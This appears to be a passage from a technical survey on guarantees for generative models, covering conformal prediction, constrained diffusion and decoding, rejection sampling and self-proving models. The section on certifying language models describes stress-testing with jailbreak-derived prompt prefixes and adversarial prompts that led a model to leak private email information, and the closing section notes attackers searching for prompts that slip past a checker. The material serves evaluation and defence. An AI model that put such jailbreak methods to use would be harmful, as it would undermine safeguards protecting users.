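2. Imagine a second distribution that is identical outside the neighbourhood, but inside it every outcome equals some other number a, such as a miss of a thousand kilometres.
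3. The examples almost always look the same under both distributions, so the method returns the same sets with almost the same probability.
4. The guarantee also applies to the second distribution. At conditions in the neighbourhood, the method's set must therefore contain a with probability close to 1 − α or more, even when the data come from the first distribution.
5. The neighbourhood can be as small as desired and a can be any number. The set therefore has to contain every number with probability at least 1 − α, which makes its average length infinite.

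Barber and colleagues point out that a useless method meets the requirement. It ignores the data and returns the entire number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each condition, similar to the one for prediction intervals.

Each assumption in the theorem suggests a way around it. The theorem doesn't apply to conditions that each have positive probability, so testing ten loading bays separately works. A known limit on how quickly outcomes change with the condition, such as a proven Lipschitz constant, rules out the sudden change in step 2.

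Developers can also choose any condition and run the generator there with 300 fresh latents, whereas the statistician in the theorem has to use whatever examples arrive. These runs give a binomial bound on s(y) at that condition. As with a grid of proofs, though, s(y) can have a narrow spike between the tested conditions.

### Large groups and stated groups

A weaker goal is a guarantee for every group of conditions above a certain size. For example, a developer might want a failure rate of at most 5% in any group that makes up at least 10% of requests. An average failure rate of 0.5% is enough, because a group this large with a failure rate above 5% would by itself push the average above 0.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, when conditions vary continuously, no distribution-free prediction method with this kind of guarantee can produce sets that are essentially narrower, on average, than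 the sets this argument gives.

They consider this unsatisfactory, since sets built for a 99.5% success rate are usually much wider than sets built for 95%. The result is more encouraging for a pass-or-fail test of a fixed generator. If 598 independent draws all succeed, then with 95% confidence the average failure rate is at most 0.5%, and the failure rate is at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of requests, including groups nobody thought to list. But the generator must actually be this reliable, because a developer can't widen its outputs as one widens a prediction interval. The protection also weakens for smaller groups, and the generator could still fail half the time on a group that makes up 1% of requests.

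If the developer lists the groups in advance, each can have its own threshold. For example, the developer might divide a robot's starting positions by room and apply split conformal prediction separately in each one. This takes more data, because a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 held-out examples in every room, or at least 990 for ten rooms. If one room accounts for only 1% of requests, random sampling needs about 9,900 requests to find 99 examples from it, unless the developer can generate starting positions in that room directly.

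Groups may also overlap. Barber and colleagues give a method that computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group containing the new condition and uses the highest one. The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the collection of groups is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. It is 3 for circles on a floor plan and d + 1 for balls in d dimensions.

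The method's intervals are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of held-out examples in the smallest permitted group. If the dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of held-out examples, a theorem shows that no method that must work for all exchangeable data can do better than the simple argument above. A guarantee over circular areas of a warehouse is therefore realistic with a moderate amount of data. For balls in a space of 1,024 image features, the theorem still applies with 500 held-out examples.

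In 2023, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès generalised the guarantee from groups to reweightings, which make some conditions more common and others less common. The developer chooses features of the condition, such as its distance from the charging dock, and the method fits a threshold that varies with them. The guarantee holds under every reweighting whose weights are a non-negative combination of the features. If each feature marks membership in a group, this includes the guarantee for stated groups.

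For example, the earlier generator x = y + 0.5z must keep x between −1 and 1. When y is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average success rate is 0.80. If requests shift so that the frequency of each y is proportional to y, the rate falls to 0.72. A guarantee for all reweightings of the form a + by would cover this shift, but not a robot that always starts at y = 1, where the success rate is 0.50.

The method needs more data as the number of features grows. With K equal-sized groups, each threshold depends on about n/K examples, so the success rate in a group can exceed its target by about K/n from rounding alone. With as many features as examples, the fitted threshold can pass through every held-out score and provides almost no information about a new one. Shahrokhi and colleagues say this method could be applied directly to GPS but do not report doing so.

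### Certifying language models over prompts

The impossibility result fits how researchers certify language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that some prompts will always produce a biased answer, since attackers keep finding them. A context of 2,000 tokens also allows about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts, too many to test. The paper therefore certifies the probability of an unbiased result over a stated distribution of prompts.

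Each trial starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The certifier draws a random prefix, adds it to every prompt in the set, and passes the model's answers to a bias detector. The trial succeeds if the detector finds no difference in treatment between the groups. Repeated trials give a Clopper–Pearson interval for the success probability. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that get round a model's safety training), or small changes to the numerical form of a jailbreak. The jailbreak-based prefixes were especially effective at bringing out biased answers. Larger models were not consistently fairer.

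The certificate applies only to the detector's output. If the detector misses a form of bias, running more trials will narrow the interval but won't correct the error.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such distributions. A program represents related scenarios as a graph, samples parts of it and turns them into prompts. One test showed with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain. Another showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

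The email result combines sampling with proof. For each sampled prompt, a tool called Beaver computes a guaranteed bound over the model's whole distribution of responses, so only the prompts need random sampling. One could certify a planner similarly by sampling starting positions and using bound propagation to bound s(y) at each one. The final guarantee would still be an average, but with no sampling error from the latents.

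These bad results also give a lower bound on the worst condition's failure rate. If a model fails on at least 24% of draws on average, some prompt in the distribution must have a failure rate of at least 24%. Sampling can therefore disprove a worst-condition guarantee over a huge space, even though it can't prove one.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed language models, because verifiers lose too much precision on large networks and need access to the weights. Their argument does not apply to a small planner whose developer has the weights and whose conditions have only a few coordinates.

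### A robot policy trained with set propagation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues combined set propagation with conformal prediction in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026). They studied simulated robot arms that act on camera images, and wanted to bound how much an arm's commanded actions change if the camera shifts slightly after installation. In their tests, the camera moved by up to 1 millimetre along each of three axes and rotated by up to 1 degree about each.

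Propagating all possible images through the vision network would give very loose bounds, so the researchers froze this network and reduced its 1,024 output features to 32. They used sets to train only the small network that turns these 32 numbers into actions. At each training step, they put a box around the 32 numbers and computed a set guaranteed to contain every action the network could produce from inputs in that box. The training objective rewarded imitating the example actions and penalised wide sets.

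After training, they calibrated a radius for the change in commanded action. They drew one random camera pose for each of 200 starting situations and recorded the largest change across 16 states from that start. The 99% radius is the 199th-smallest of these 200 values. The table gives this radius for four training methods on a task in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer. Each method had three training runs, and a smaller radius is better.

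| Training run | Set-based training | Training against the worst change found by search | Consistency between camera views | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.111 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| Run 2 | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.181 |
| Run 3 | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Median | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.191 |

Set-based training gave the smallest radius in every run. Huang and colleagues report a 2.09-fold reduction compared with imitation alone. This is the median of the three run-by-run ratios, while the ratio of the two medians is 1.72. On 100 new starting situations, 99% to 100% of the scores fell within the radius. In a separate check, the set-based policies completed at least 86% of attempts, so the smaller radius did not come from an arm that had stopped moving.

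The results were less clear on a wider set of ten tasks, with a single training run each and a simpler comparison method. The radius was smaller on nine tasks, but only three of the set-based policies succeeded in at least 85% of attempts both with and without camera shifts. Among these three, the radius shrank on two and grew on the bowl-and-drawer task, from 0.250 to 0.293. On one of the other seven tasks, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048, but the success rate without camera shifts also fell, from 60% to 30%.

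The set propagation does not prove the final radius, because the box around the 32 numbers is itself estimated from sampled camera shifts. That box contained all the shifted features in only 76% to 100% of the test situations, depending on the run. The computed action sets were also typically about 16 times wider than the largest change an attack could find inside the same box, and over 500 times wider for the other training methods. Huang and colleagues say that a proven map from camera poses to the 32 numbers would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee.

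For now, the guarantee is an average over starting situations and camera poses. The test draws all six pose coordinates evenly from their ranges, so a corner region that spans 46% of each range contains about 1% of the poses. The 99% guarantee would still hold if the robot exceeded the radius at every pose in that corner. A real camera that shifts into that corner may stay there for weeks, and the robot could then exceed the radius on every run.

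## Can a sampler be built that cannot break a constraint?

If the last step of a sampler replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one, every output meets the constraint, whatever the network produced before that step. A developer can prove this from the constraint and the correction step alone, without bounding the network's activations or testing individual conditions.

For example, suppose the output of the generator x = y + 0.5z must lie in [−1, 1]. A final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1 keeps the output in that range for every y and every z. This is a simultaneous guarantee with probability 1 over all conditions. It covers y = 10, where the original generator practically never meets the constraint, and the narrow spike near y = 0.505 that a grid of 101 proofs missed.

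Let C(y) be the set of acceptable outputs at condition y. The argument requires that C(y) is known in a form the correction step can compute with, that it contains at least one output, and that the step's result lies inside it. The argument does not depend on the training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a model trained on videos of an object falling under Earth's gravity was used to generate videos for the Moon and other planets. The correction step computes the object's position from the equations of motion, erases the object where the model drew it, and redraws it at the computed position.

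### Projection onto the allowed set

Projection means moving a point to the nearest point of an allowed set. Neuro-symbolic diffusion, the method of Christopher and colleagues, projects throughout the denoising process:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step, including any fresh noise.
2. Find the point of C(y) nearest to the result.
3. Start the next denoising step from that point.

For text and molecules, the model holds a list of token probabilities for each position in a sequence. Projection then replaces these with the closest probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which the most probable tokens form an allowed sequence.

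Finding the nearest point is an optimisation problem. For a sample x, the solver looks for a point v that minimises

‖x − v‖² + λ·φ(v) + (μ/2)·φ(v)²,

where φ(v) is the amount by which v violates the constraint. After a round of gradient steps on v, the solver raises λ and μ so that violations cost more, then repeats. It stops when φ(v) falls below a tolerance or when it reaches an iteration limit. If C(y) is convex and some point satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, this procedure converges to the exact projection. The feasibility guarantee of Christopher and colleagues is for this convex case.

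The guarantee depends only on the last projection. The earlier ones are meant to make the last one small, so that it distorts the output less. Christopher and colleagues prove that, late in the process, a step from a projected sample needs no more correction on average than a step from an unprojected one. Their proof treats denoising as a climb towards a single peak of the data density. The result does not apply to a planner that can pass a pillar on either side, because its data density has at least two peaks.

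The table compares neuro-symbolic diffusion with similar diffusion models that do not project. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower is better.

| Requirement | Violations without projection | Violations with projection | Change in other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule passes five filters linked to toxicity | 8% to 17% per filter | 0% | Novel, non-toxic molecules rise from 132 to 474 (with the novelty projection) |
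| Molecule is valid and new | 70.8% | 1.4% | As above |
| Molecule is easy to synthesise (strictest threshold) | 89.4% | 0% | Novel molecules fall from 345 to 36 |
| Text has a low toxicity score (strictest threshold) | 32.1% | 0% | Mean perplexity rises from 46.7 to 61.6 |

Projection more than tripled the number of novel molecules that passed the toxicity filters, but the strict limit on synthesis cut the number of novel molecules to about a tenth. Much of the molecular "projection" consists of hand-written chemical edits. To remove an aldehyde, for instance, the program tries to turn it into an alcohol or a ketone, and if that fails, it alters the carbon–oxygen bond or deletes the oxygen.

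The guarantee weakens when the allowed set is not convex, as when a robot must stay clear of a pillar. A gradient-based solver can get stuck in such a set, for example when moving a robot away from one obstacle pushes it into another. On practical maps with rooms and corridors, Christopher and colleagues found collision-free paths in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. These are good planning results, since a competing planner succeeded in 45% of cases with nine robots, but they fall short of a guarantee.

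A projection can be exact even when the constraint isn't convex. In another experiment, images of a material had to contain exactly K dark pixels. Christopher and colleagues call this problem convex, which is wrong because two images can each have one dark pixel, in different places, while their average has none. The program can still find the nearest allowed image by sorting the pixels by brightness, then darkening or lightening those closest to the threshold until exactly K are dark.

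### Barrier functions and a shrinking tube

A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive when x is in the allowed set and negative when it is not. Control engineers use it to keep a machine inside that set by limiting how quickly h may fall as it approaches zero. A diffusion sampler can use the same rule, with denoising steps in place of time. However, the sampler starts from pure noise, which is usually outside the allowed set.

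SafeDiffuser, from 2023, handles this by requiring the sample to enter the set by a deadline. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, argue that this can cause aggressive steering, because the correction relies on a term that grows without limit as the deadline approaches. Their alternative starts with a relaxed constraint and tightens it gradually:

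h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t).

The slack ε(t) starts large enough to include the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the final step. Suppose the requirement is x ≤ 1, so h(x) = 1 − x, and the noise starts at x = 3. Then h = −2 and the slack starts at 2. If the slack shrinks evenly over ten steps, the upper limit on x falls by 0.2 per step, from 3 to 1. Gadginmath and colleagues call this shrinking region a safety tube.

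At each step, the new value of h̃ must be at least (1 − αΔt) times the old one, where Δt is the step length and α is a chosen rate. If αΔt is at most 1, a value that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. The slack is zero at the end, so the finished sample satisfies h(x) ≥ 0. This theorem holds for every sequence of noise draws, every network and every shape of allowed set, as long as the sampler satisfies the condition at every step.

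At each step, the sampler draws the noise first and then computes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If it chose the correction first, an unusually large draw could still break the condition, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

The condition can be hard to solve exactly when h is curved, so the algorithm replaces h with a linear approximation at the current point. Each step then becomes a small quadratic program (an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints). For a single constraint, the solution is a simple formula that moves the sample along the gradient of h.

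Gadginmath and colleagues report that every finished sample in their experiments met its constraint:

- *A chaotic physical system.* The model generated 10-second trajectories that had to follow the equations of motion to within a small average error.
- *Bedroom images.* A chosen patch had to match a picture of a window. Outside the patch, a measure of diversity fell from 7.35 to about 6.6, and generation took about 13% longer.
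- *A robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block.* Consecutive waypoints had to form a smooth path. The original policy broke the limit 14 times per episode on average, and the corrected one never did in 100 episodes. The task score stayed at 0.92, while the time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. (The limit applies to the planned waypoints, not to the arm's actual motion.)

These results do not follow from the theorem, because the algorithm enforces only the straight-line approximation. Suppose the allowed set is a disc of radius 1 and a sample sits on its edge. A move of 0.1 along the tangent satisfies the approximation exactly but ends about 0.005 outside the disc.

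Such errors can add up, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the total. When the sampler adds noise, the error at each step is roughly proportional to the step length. Halving the step length halves each error but doubles the number of steps, so shorter steps alone may not remove the accumulated error. Without a bound on that error, the 100% figure is only a success rate on a finite sample. Even if 500 images had no violations, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

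The settings stated for the physics experiment are incompatible with the theorem's condition. With α = 0.5 and a total sampling time of 1, h̃ must end at no less than 60% of its starting value of 0.1, so the final h would have to be at least 0.06. But h was defined as a tolerance of 0.001 minus the average squared error, so it can never exceed 0.001. The finished trajectories may still have met the constraint, but the theorem does not guarantee that they did.

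### Removing tokens that cannot lead to a valid text

Text often has to obey a formal grammar, such as the rules of the JSON data format. Most language models write one token at a time. Constrained decoding checks every possible next token against the grammar and removes any that would make a valid ending impossible. Any completed text therefore obeys the grammar, by induction, because a valid ending exists at the start and each permitted token preserves at least one.

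A token limit can cut the text off before it is complete. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, tested this with GPT-2 Large on patterns such as "the second word must be *cat*", and only 20.5% of the outputs satisfied their pattern. If the model gives "cat" a low probability as the second word, it can keep adding letters to the first word until it runs out of tokens. One remedy is to include the limit in the check and remove every token that leaves too little room for a valid ending.

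Some diffusion language models fill in blank positions in any order, often several at once, so checking each position separately does not ensure that the output meets the constraint. For example, if two fields must hold the same name, "Alice" and "Bob" may each be valid in either field, but the model could write "Alice" in one and "Bob" in the other in the same step.

*Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) presents FactorDLM, a decoder that cannot break a constraint. The model scores the possible values at each blank position. The decoder combines these scores with tables that rule out forbidden combinations, then computes the best complete assignment that satisfies every constraint. It keeps only the values the model is most confident about and runs the model again to fill the remaining blanks. A valid completion exists after every step, so the finished output is always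 valid.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of positions the decoder has to handle together. For some constraints this number is small. If ten answers, each chosen from four options, must appear twice in the same order, FactorDLM needs ten tables of 16 entries, one for each matching pair, while a left-to-right checker needs at least 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. For other constraints the tables become too large, and the program rejects the problem without attempting it, as it did for 110 of 1,483 puzzles that involved placing queens on a chessboard.

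All 4,516 outputs that FactorDLM produced for two families of models were valid. Without constraints, 0% to 79% of outputs were valid, depending on the task. The constraint computation added 0.4% to 6.9% to the running time.

Valid outputs could still be wrong. In one task, the model had to combine three given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. The constraints ensured a well-formed expression but did not check the arithmetic. At most 1.4% of the expressions were correct, while a random valid expression is correct 1.0% of the time. In Sudoku, all the answers were correct, but only because the rules and clues leave a single solution, which the decoder would have found without any information from the model.

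Continuous diffusion language models never hold a partial text during denoising, so there are no tokens to remove. Diffinity, a method by Kim and colleagues, computes the probability that the current sample would decode to a valid text. To steer the sample towards valid text, it adds the gradient of the logarithm of this probability to each denoising step. For example, suppose the valid words are "cat" and "cut". If the current probabilities are 0.7 for "c" in the first position, 0.3 for "a" and 0.5 for "u" in the second, and 1 for "t" in the third, the probability of a valid word is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 1 = 0.56.

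The next table compares Diffinity with two constrained decoders. LLaDA is a diffusion language model that fills in blanks, and DINGO is a decoder that enforces patterns on its output. An AI judge scored fluency from 0 to 100. Perplexity and fluency are for the natural-language patterns, and values in brackets are for the same model without constraints.

| Method | Valid JSON | Natural-language pattern met | Perplexity | Fluency |
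|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with constrained decoding | 77.0% | 20.5% | 68 to 402, by type of pattern | 37.2 |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 63.3% | nearly 100% | 222.8 (23.9) | about 4 |
| Diffinity | 68.4% | 92.9% | 60.0 (61.6) | 35.8 (46.0) |

Diffinity gives no hard guarantee, but its outputs read much better than LLaDA's under DINGO. The setup with the highest rate of valid outputs on the natural-language patterns produced almost unreadable text.

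### When the constraint is unknown or impossible

A correction step can only enforce the constraint it receives. A warehouse map may give the exact set of collision-free paths from every starting position, but if a neural network has to find the obstacles in a camera image, the guarantee covers only the obstacles the network finds.

Enforcing a limit on a learned score also doesn't guarantee that the output meets the real requirement. In the text experiment, Christopher and colleagues measured the 0% toxicity violations with a classifier they trained, so a toxic sentence with a low score would count as a success. Gadginmath and colleagues tried to use classifiers as barrier functions for the content of images, but this failed on several occasions because the classifiers gave unsafe images a high safety score and the correction never switched on.

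Many image generators denoise a compressed version of the image, which a second network, the decoder, then expands. Gadginmath and colleagues applied their method to one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the required window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which cannot be inverted exactly. But they evaluate their barrier function on the decoded image, so any compressed image that satisfied it would decode to an acceptable picture. More likely, either no compressed image decodes to the required window, or the approximate steps did not reach one.

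Some conditions, such as a start inside an obstacle, have no acceptable output, so C(y) is empty and has no nearest point. A numerical solver may still return something when it reaches its iteration limit, so the sampler needs a final check and should return nothing if it fails. FactorDLM reports an error if its constraints leave no possible assignment. To promise an output at every condition, a developer would also have to prove that C(y) is never empty and that the solver always succeeds.

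### How enforcement changes the outputs

The corrected one-line generator meets its requirement at every condition, but at some conditions it produces the same output much of the time. At y = 1, the original output is above 1 whenever z is positive, which happens half the time. Projection moves these outputs to exactly 1, so half of all outputs are identical. The table gives the share of identical outputs at several conditions and compares the average projected output with the average of the original outputs that already met the requirement.

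| Condition y | Outputs moved to the boundary | Average after projection | Average of acceptable original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

At y = 3, the generator returns almost the same output every time. The guarantee is as strong there as at y = 0, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the lack of variety. If x is a vehicle's position in its lane, almost every plan generated at y = 3 puts the vehicle on the lane's edge.

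Outputs on the boundary also have no margin against rounding errors or disturbances. Projecting onto a slightly smaller set leaves some margin, but it moves even more outputs to the new boundary.

Barrier functions can have a similar effect, because the correction moves a sample only as far as necessary. In Gadginmath and colleagues' physics experiment, the final value of h was close to zero, so the trajectory used almost the entire error tolerance.

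Removing tokens distorts the distribution in another way. Suppose a model starts a text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that 1% of its continuations are valid after A, compared with 90% after B. Valid texts that start with A then have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about 9% of valid samples should start with A. A decoder that only removes tokens that cannot lead to a valid text still starts with A 90% of the time, because at least one valid text starts with A. It then forces continuations to which the model assigns very low probability.

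### Keeping outputs close to the original model

Discarding finished outputs that break the constraint preserves the relative probabilities of the rest, but it can take many attempts. Methods that correct a sample during generation are designed to limit how much they distort those probabilities.

One approach is to make most of the correction early. A diffusion model settles the rough layout of an image while the sample is still noisy and adds the details later, so an early correction gives the network time to adapt the rest of the image. In the physics experiment, most of the correction happened in the first fifth of the process, and little remained after the first two fifths. Gadginmath and colleagues compared this approach, using a barrier method, with repeated projection on a bedroom image whose lower third had to be dark. Projection produced something like a strip of black tape across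 the picture, while the barrier method produced dark furniture. The comparison uses single images, so it does not show how often either result occurs.

Stopping the correction too early degrades the result, though. When Gadginmath and colleagues switched it off for the last 5% of the process, the required window looked unchanged. Switching it off for the last 30% made the window lose its fine lines, and at 60% the window substantially violated the constraint.

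Gadginmath and colleagues also give an upper bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and original distributions. The proof treats each correction as a fixed shift of the Gaussian noise, but the correction depends on the noise, so the bound can fail. It fails for the one-line generator at y = 1, treated as a one-step sampler with only the upper limit x ≤ 1. The claimed bound is 0.25. Half the time, however, the corrected output is exactly 1, a value with probability zero under the original distribution, so the true divergence is infinite. Making the smallest correction at each step may still be sensible, but it does not guarantee that the distribution stays close to the original.

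*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* addresses a different problem, in which a planner proposes a path that the safety module cannot correct well. For example, the planner may tend to propose paths on one side of an obstacle when the module can only correct paths on the other side. The method therefore generates the plan and its correction together. At each denoising step, it predicts several finished plans and several corrections, then weights each pair by how well the two fit together. Pairs that break the constraint get a weight of zero. The weighted average determines the next step, so the plan moves towards paths that the module can correct.

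This weighting does not need the gradient of the constraint, so it is useful when a complicated optimiser computes the correction. It does not guarantee a feasible result either, so the method applies a final optimisation step to any pair that still breaks the constraint. The guarantee comes from that step, and joint sampling only reduces how much the step has to change the pair.

For text, a decoder can generate several valid outputs and use the model's probabilities to choose among them. Su and Zhang tested this on schedules for meeting three people, where the constraints ensured that the meetings and travel times fitted together, but not that the schedule was optimal. They sampled eight valid schedules, wrote each one out as ordinary sentences, and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The share of optimal schedules rose from 12% to 49% for the model Dream and from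 53% to 97% for LLaDA. This took more than ten times as much model computation as generating a single valid schedule.

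## What does rejecting bad outputs guarantee for every prompt?

A system can also leave the generator unchanged, check each finished output, and release only those that pass. If the checker is exact, meaning that it passes outputs that meet the specification and fails all others, then every released output is correct. As with a final correction step, this holds at every condition, however badly the generator performs. However, the system may return nothing if it finds no acceptable output.

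Programs can check many requirements exactly. For example, a short program can compute the STL robustness value of a finished path or test whether a text is valid JSON. No program can decide exactly whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or off-topic, so guarantees for open-ended prompts are weaker.

### How many tries does it take?

Suppose the system draws a fresh latent for each try. Each output passes with probability s(y), so without a limit on tries the average number of draws is 1/s(y). With a limit of T tries, the system refuses with probability

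(1 − s(y))ᵀ,

and the average number of draws falls to (1 − (1 − s(y))ᵀ)/s(y).

For the maze GAN of Giacomarra and colleagues, s(y) was about 0.08, so finding an acceptable path takes 12.5 draws on average. With a limit of 20 draws, the planner returns no path for 0.92²⁰ ≈ 19% of requests. Raising the limit to 56 reduces this to below 1%, and 56 draws take about 0.07 seconds at their reported generation speed.

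The refusal rate can vary greatly between conditions. The table shows this for the generator x = y + 0.5z, where x must lie in [−1, 1].

| Condition y | s(y) | Average draws, no limit | Refusals with 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 1.05 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.00003 | about 32,000 | 99.9% |

At y = 3, projection produces almost the same output every time, while rejection produces almost no outputs. An operator would notice the refusals sooner than the lack of variety.

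Rejection keeps the relative probabilities of all acceptable outputs, whereas certified guidance keeps them only inside its boxes.

A lower bound on s(y) gives an upper bound on how often the system refuses a request. For this generator, splitting the conditions proved that s(y) is at least 0.48 for every y from −1 to 1, so with 20 tries the system refuses at most about 2 requests in a million for each of these conditions. A guarantee about the average over conditions is much less useful here, because a robot that always succeeds at nine loading bays and never at the tenth still refuses every request from the tenth, however often it tries.

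### Guiding the sampler towards acceptable outputs

Rejection takes a lot of computation when acceptable outputs are rare. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, reduce that computation by steering a diffusion model towards outputs that will pass. Their method needs only pass-or-fail labels on finished examples.

It learns a function h(xₜ, t), the probability that a noisy sample xₜ at step t will end up as an acceptable output. Jaiswal and Farooque add noise to labelled real images and train a small network to predict the labels from the noisy versions. At each generation step, the sampler adds the gradient of log h, much as Diffinity does for valid text. A multiplier sets the strength.

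With a multiplier of 1, this correction would give the same distribution as rejection if h and the diffusion model's score were exact and the starting noise came from the right distribution. In practice, h and the score are both estimates, and Jaiswal and Farooque use multipliers larger than 1.

One comparison of guidance with rejection used small images whose pixels had to satisfy simple rules. A guided step took about 6% longer than an ordinary one.

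| Requirement | Pass rate, original model | Pass rate, guided | Reduction in sampling time per accepted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of red pixels | 30.8% | 97.2% | 3.0-fold |
| Brightness of the upper half | 22.5% | 99.5% | 4.2-fold |
| Share of red pixels, much stricter | 1.7% | 95.5% to 99.0% | 53- to 55-fold |

The saving is largest where rejection is slowest. The last figure has a range of 38 to 77, because 2,000 samples give only a rough estimate of a 1.7% pass rate. The comparison also leaves out the work of labelling data and training a network for each requirement.

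Some guided images still fail, so the guarantee must come from a final check. Guidance makes that check much less likely to end in refusal. With up to three tries, the original model would fail to produce an acceptable image under the strictest rule about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 95.5%, the guided model would fail about once in 11,000 requests.

Jaiswal and Farooque found that the size of each correction matters as well as its direction. The gradient of log h equals the gradient of h divided by h, so samples that are unlikely to pass tend to get larger corrections. When they made the corrections the same size for every sample at each step, keeping the average size unchanged, pass rates fell by 17.0 to 18.5 points for two of the rules.

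Strong guidance can reduce variety. For small molecules that had to pass a property filter, it raised the pass rate from 54.3% to 96.8% but lowered the share of distinct molecules from 98.0% to 83.2%. An even stronger setting raised the pass rate to 99.5% and lowered the distinct share to 63.2%.

Guidance was also less reliable with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. When images had to be nearly greyscale, guidance raised the average pass rate across prompts from 7.2% to 60.0%. Some prompts may have a much lower rate, and a system with a fixed limit on tries would often refuse them.

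### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers are easier to check when the model supplies evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then convince a separate program, the verifier, that the answer is right. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. A human writes it and proves two properties:

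- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, no model can make the verifier accept with probability above δ, a small number called the soundness error.
- *Completeness*: for every input, some ideal prover can always convince the verifier of the right answer.

Soundness holds even if the model has access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the model was trained or whether someone chose the input to make it fail.

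The trained model's guarantee holds only on average. Amit and colleagues define the model's verifiability as the probability, over a stated distribution of inputs, that it gives an answer that the verifier accepts. A model with verifiability β is right at least β − δ of the time on that distribution, but it may fail to prove anything on some inputs.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair (−1, 1), because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that this equation holds. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so δ = 0.

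The table gives results for a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters.

| Training | Correct | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. The last method instead showed the model some steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the proof.

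The second row shows that a sound checker can reject many correct answers. The model was right 98.8% of the time, but a system that released only proven answers would have withheld more than a third of its output, nearly all of it correct. Intermediate steps reduced the share of correct but unproven answers to less than 3%.

A user who rejects an unproven answer can ask the model to try again. If δ is above zero, each try is another chance to accept a wrong answer, so the probability of accepting one within T tries can be as high as Tδ, by Boole's inequality.

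Finding a greatest common divisor is easy without a neural network, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers. The theory applies much more broadly, because verifiers of this kind exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But these problems all have precisely defined right answers, and the current training methods need a separate model for each kind of problem.

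### When the checker makes mistakes

For open-ended prompts, developers usually have a second neural network or a person judge the output. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research on verifying model outputs assumes the checker is correct.

Even a small error rate can undermine the guarantee at conditions where good outputs are rare. Suppose a checker passes every good output and 1% of bad ones, and the system keeps drawing until something passes. The share of bad outputs among those it releases is

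0.01(1 − s(y)) / (0.01(1 − s(y)) + s(y)).

The share of accepted outputs that are bad depends on s(y), the fraction of generated outputs that are good for prompt y. This share is 1% when s(y) = 0.5, about 10% when s(y) = 0.08, and 91% when s(y) = 0.001. It rises even though the checker is equally accurate in all three cases, because at s(y) = 0.001 the checker receives about a thousand bad outputs for every good one.

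A limit of five tries keeps the probability of releasing a bad output to at most 5%, because each try releases one with probability at most 1%. However, this assumes that the 1% bound holds at every prompt. A developer who measured it on a sample of prompts knows only an average across prompts, and an attacker can search for prompts whose bad outputs pass the checker.

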